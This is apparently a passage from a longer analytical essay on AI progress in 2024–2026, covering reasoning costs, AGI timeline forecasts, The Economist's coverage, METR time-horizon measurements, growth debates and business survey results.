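Longer reasoning can lower the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, playing the games in the standard setup, the model scored 35.2% for about $50,000 with reasoning turned off and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. Presumably the model wastes fewer moves when it plans them.

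So the running cost of any particular ability has not been a lasting limit. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose threefold to 18-fold a year over the same period, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of the test constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast.

Total spending can also rise while each job gets cheaper. If the price of a job falls to a fifth and customers order 20 times as many, the bill quadruples. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433m in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's was growing threefold a year. These totals include training, so they don't show how much was spent on answering questions. Much of the new demand comes from agents, models that carry out long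 tasks by themselves and use tokens continuously without waiting for a person. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suggests that the cost of the tasks agents can complete may be growing even faster than the length of those tasks.

Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, a 2026 essay on the technology business, disputes the idea that reasoning models gave software a meaningful cost per user. A company that owns AI chips will run them all the time anyway, and the electricity costs little next to the chips. But serving one customer uses chips that could have served another. Microsoft, for example, missed investors' expectations for its cloud business because it had kept chips for its own products. The distinction makes little difference to pricing while chips are scarce, because an answer that takes 100 times the compute still displaces 100 ordinary ones.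 The essay suggests this scarcity was one reason Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited number of companies able to pay for it.

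## How did the paper weigh short AGI timelines against scepticism?

The Economist took up AGI in the first of the two Babbage episodes, on 4 September 2024, just before reasoning models changed the debate. The guests disagreed widely. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has long doubted that language models understand much. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived in the ways that matter most.

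The second episode came out a week later. In its description, The Economist noted that language models can seem human-like but work very differently from people, and asked how scientists might make them better at reasoning. OpenAI announced o1 the next day. It was still a language model, but it reasoned much better than its predecessors after a different kind of training. Critics who had treated weak reasoning as proof that AI needed a new technology now needed other evidence, though o1 didn't settle whether language models were the right route to AGI.

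### The July 2025 issue

Within months the heads of the leading companies were giving dates for AGI, as Wiblin (2026) recalled in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Altman said OpenAI was confident that it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years.

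The Economist's issue of 26 July 2025 responded to claims of this kind. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the lead article set out the bosses' prediction that AI would soon beat the average person at all cognitive tasks. The Economist did not endorse the prediction, but argued that nobody needs to "put high odds" on it to see that it deserves thought, because the consequences would be as great as anything in economic history.

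That is a good reason to study a forecast, but it isn't enough to decide how to act on it. A company considering a 20-year office lease needs to know whether the chance of AGI is 2% or 40%, and the passages Wladawsky-Berger quotes give no figure.

The definition of AGI also shifted within the issue. The article on growth described it as able to outperform most people at most desk jobs. That is a lower bar than beating the average person at everything, since a system could do most office work and still fail at some things nearly everyone finds easy.

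### Growth of 30% a year, or 1% in a decade

According to the growth article, believers in Silicon Valley thought AGI would soon raise economic growth to 20-30% a year or more. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in just under four years and reaches about six times its original size in ten. Over the same decade, it reaches nearly 14 times its original size at 30% and grows by 22% at a more familiar 2%.

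The believers pointed out that for most of history any sustained growth would have sounded preposterous. The economic reasoning is that a country can build more factories and offices every year but can't quickly produce more workers, so each addition to its equipment tends to raise output less than the last. If AI can do people's work, a company can in effect buy more workers by buying chips. It can spend the extra output on still more chips and use some of the AI to improve the technology itself. Growth then reinforces itself until something else runs short, such as electricity, chip factories or the kinds of work that AI can't do.

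Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, expected AI to add no more than about 1% to American output over a decade. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary of his May 2024 paper, Acemoglu reasoned that AI would mostly make existing work more efficient in the near future, so its effect would depend on how much of that work companies automated. He expected this to be less than 5% of all tasks. He accepted that AI could eventually transform scientific research.

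A rough calculation shows how such an estimate can be so low. When a technology makes some work cheaper, output rises by about the share of work affected multiplied by the saving. If AI cuts the cost of 5% of the economy's work by 20%, output rises by about 5% × 20%, or 1%.

Even if AI affected half of all work, the same saving would add 10% once, not the 20% every year of explosive growth. So the two sides disagreed about more than how quickly companies would adopt AI. Acemoglu treated AI as a cheaper way to do existing tasks, while the believers treated it as a new supply of workers and researchers. If the believers are right, his method no longer applies. His estimate also came out four months before o1, when there was less reason to expect AI that could take over whole jobs.

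The Economist did not take a side. It noted that financial markets were very far from pricing in explosive growth, despite the high valuations of technology companies. But it added that AI had beaten forecasts of its abilities for most of a decade, and that investors would get a big surprise if economic forecasts were equally behind. That condition is the weak point, because people who underestimate how soon a model will pass an exam haven't necessarily underestimated how soon companies will reorganise themselves around it.

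### Apple's case that reasoning models break down

Technical sceptics gained a new argument that summer from "The Illusion of Thinking", a study by six researchers at Apple. Wladawsky-Berger, who had come across the study through a Wall Street Journal column, discusses it alongside The Economist's articles. The researchers gave reasoning models and ordinary language models increasingly complex puzzles. The ordinary models did better on the simplest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both failed completely beyond a certain complexity. The researchers took this failure as evidence that the models could not reason in the way their makers claimed.

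One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Alex Lawsen, who wrote an early reply with the help of Anthropic's Claude, objected that the longest solutions exceeded the models' limits on answer length. The models could write a short program to print the moves when he asked for one. He also found that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model that failed to solve them had not made a mistake.

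These objections weaken the finding of total collapse but don't refute it. Apple's researchers had also observed that the models wrote shorter chains of reasoning as puzzles approached the point of failure, even though they had room to continue. A length limit doesn't explain that. But failing to carry out thousands of steps by hand without a mistake is weak evidence about whether a system can reason, since most people would fail too.

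### GPT-5 and the "neat curve"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Five days later The Economist described it as sitting on a "neat curve of growing utility over time", and asked which other companies were on the curve and where it was taking humanity. The paper gave no measure of utility, so nobody can check the curve. Its description was at odds with much of the press.

In *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published in Obsolete, Garrison Lovely collected the more pessimistic coverage of AI progress but didn't mention The Economist. New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than it already was, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

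Lovely mainly complained that people were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. He also asked the New Scientist reporter which tests showed a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the reporter named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93%. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, neither test could have shown a second jump of the same size. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

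Time horizons avoid this ceiling, at least for a while. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by the time human experts need. METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks of varying length and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks for human experts, and the model may finish them in minutes.

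Lovely quoted METR's estimates for each generation. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Model | Months after the previous one | 50% time horizon | Increase | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | | 9 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 34 | 5 minutes | 33× | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27× | 6.1 |

Lovely conceded that this suggested a relative slowdown, because 27 is less than 33. But the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was five months shorter than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the horizon doubled slightly faster during it. He therefore conceded too much, and a "neat curve" was a fair description, at least on this measure.

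People who had hoped for more than steady progress still had reason to be disappointed. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but without a very large jump. Lovely acknowledged doubts about what such tests measure. In one METR experiment, AI tools appeared to slow programmers down while the programmers believed they were working faster. In another, AI-written code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it.

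### Why forecasts moved out, then back in

Many specialists became more cautious in the second half of 2025, for reasons largely unrelated to GPT-5's launch. At the start of the year, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, expected AGI in July 2031. By January 2026 they expected it in November 2033.

Wiblin attributed part of the change to the costs of longer reasoning and reinforcement learning that Ord had analysed. He attributed another part to disappointment that the skills models gained from training on mathematics and programming had not carried over to messier work as many had expected. Models became much better at mathematics but still could not reliably book a flight. An employee of one AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timeline because it ruled out one route to very fast progress.

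In an interview with The Economist, *Dwarkesh Patel*, the podcaster said that models were getting more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predicted. One explanation for this gap is that models don't learn on the job. A new employee improves over the first few months as they find out what works, whereas a model levels off almost at once.

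Wiblin nevertheless rejected the story that progress had stopped, and pointed out that even well-known sceptics such as Marcus now put human-level AI only about ten years away. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI fully automated AI research in 2027.

Measured progress did not slow. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its method and cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models.

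Later, the forecasts began to look too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters thought the 80% time horizon would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

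The error was largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Later models were able to produce long, original chains of reasoning, whatever had caused the failures on Apple's puzzles.

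Todd found that "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18. This supports The Economist's decision to take the bosses' claims seriously, though a record of 18 months provides little evidence about their more distant predictions.

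### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence for short timelines came in November 2026, after Anthropic had let METR examine internal data for about 11 weeks and interview its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that much of the speed-up came from AI helping with the work.

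Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply revised its dates. It had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's central estimate that the pace of progress had doubled and its guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was under 4%.

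All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company would then rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35-65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, a much higher standard than either definition in The Economist's July issue.

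Their forecasts have moved a lot. Wiblin recalled that an update around the end of 2025 pushed their dates back by one to two years, after they allowed for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought his date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change and admitted that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to automating a programmer's job. Honest forecasters should revise their dates when evidence arrives, but frequent revision means a date published in November could easily look wrong by spring.

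The November change rests more on METR's report than on any other source, and outsiders can check little of that report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. The case for 2027 is far weaker at the bottom of that range. Lifland and colleagues also have other methods, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some of these rely on Anthropic employees' accounts of their own productivity, which may be too optimistic.

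Public tests may not settle the question. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had already reported in January that its test suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do.

### The economy so far

None of this has produced explosive growth, or any large effect on GDP or employment. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed had expected no such effects by now, so people could foresee rapid progress in AI without expecting rapid economic change. The Economist's growth article had inferred from errors in forecasting AI progress that forecasts of its economic effects could be wrong too, but events have not yet borne that out.

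AI sales are the partial exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90bn in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100bn by July. That is extraordinary for such young companies, though it is only about 0.3% of America's roughly $30trn economy.

Businesses report the same gap that Patel described. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) present a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, and about 6% reported a significant effect worth at least 5% of profit. These are respondents' impressions, and a company that passes its savings on to customers might see no extra profit. Still, if AI were already replacing large amounts of labour,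 the share of respondents attributing profit to it should have risen.

Respondents have also expected more job losses than occurred. In the 2025 survey, 32% predicted that AI would reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year, about double the share who later reported a reduction. In 2026, 39% predicted a reduction.

Acemoglu's estimate therefore holds for now, though most of the decade it covers is still to come. The claim of 20-30% growth has not been properly tested either, because it was about what would happen after AGI.

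Investors remain sceptical of AI spending. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, a record net 38% said companies were overinvesting in AI, and 52% expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months (Stringham, 2026, *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*). These answers don't necessarily imply doubt about AGI, because a fund manager could expect AI to transform the economy and still doubt that the companies paying for the data centres will keep much of the profit.
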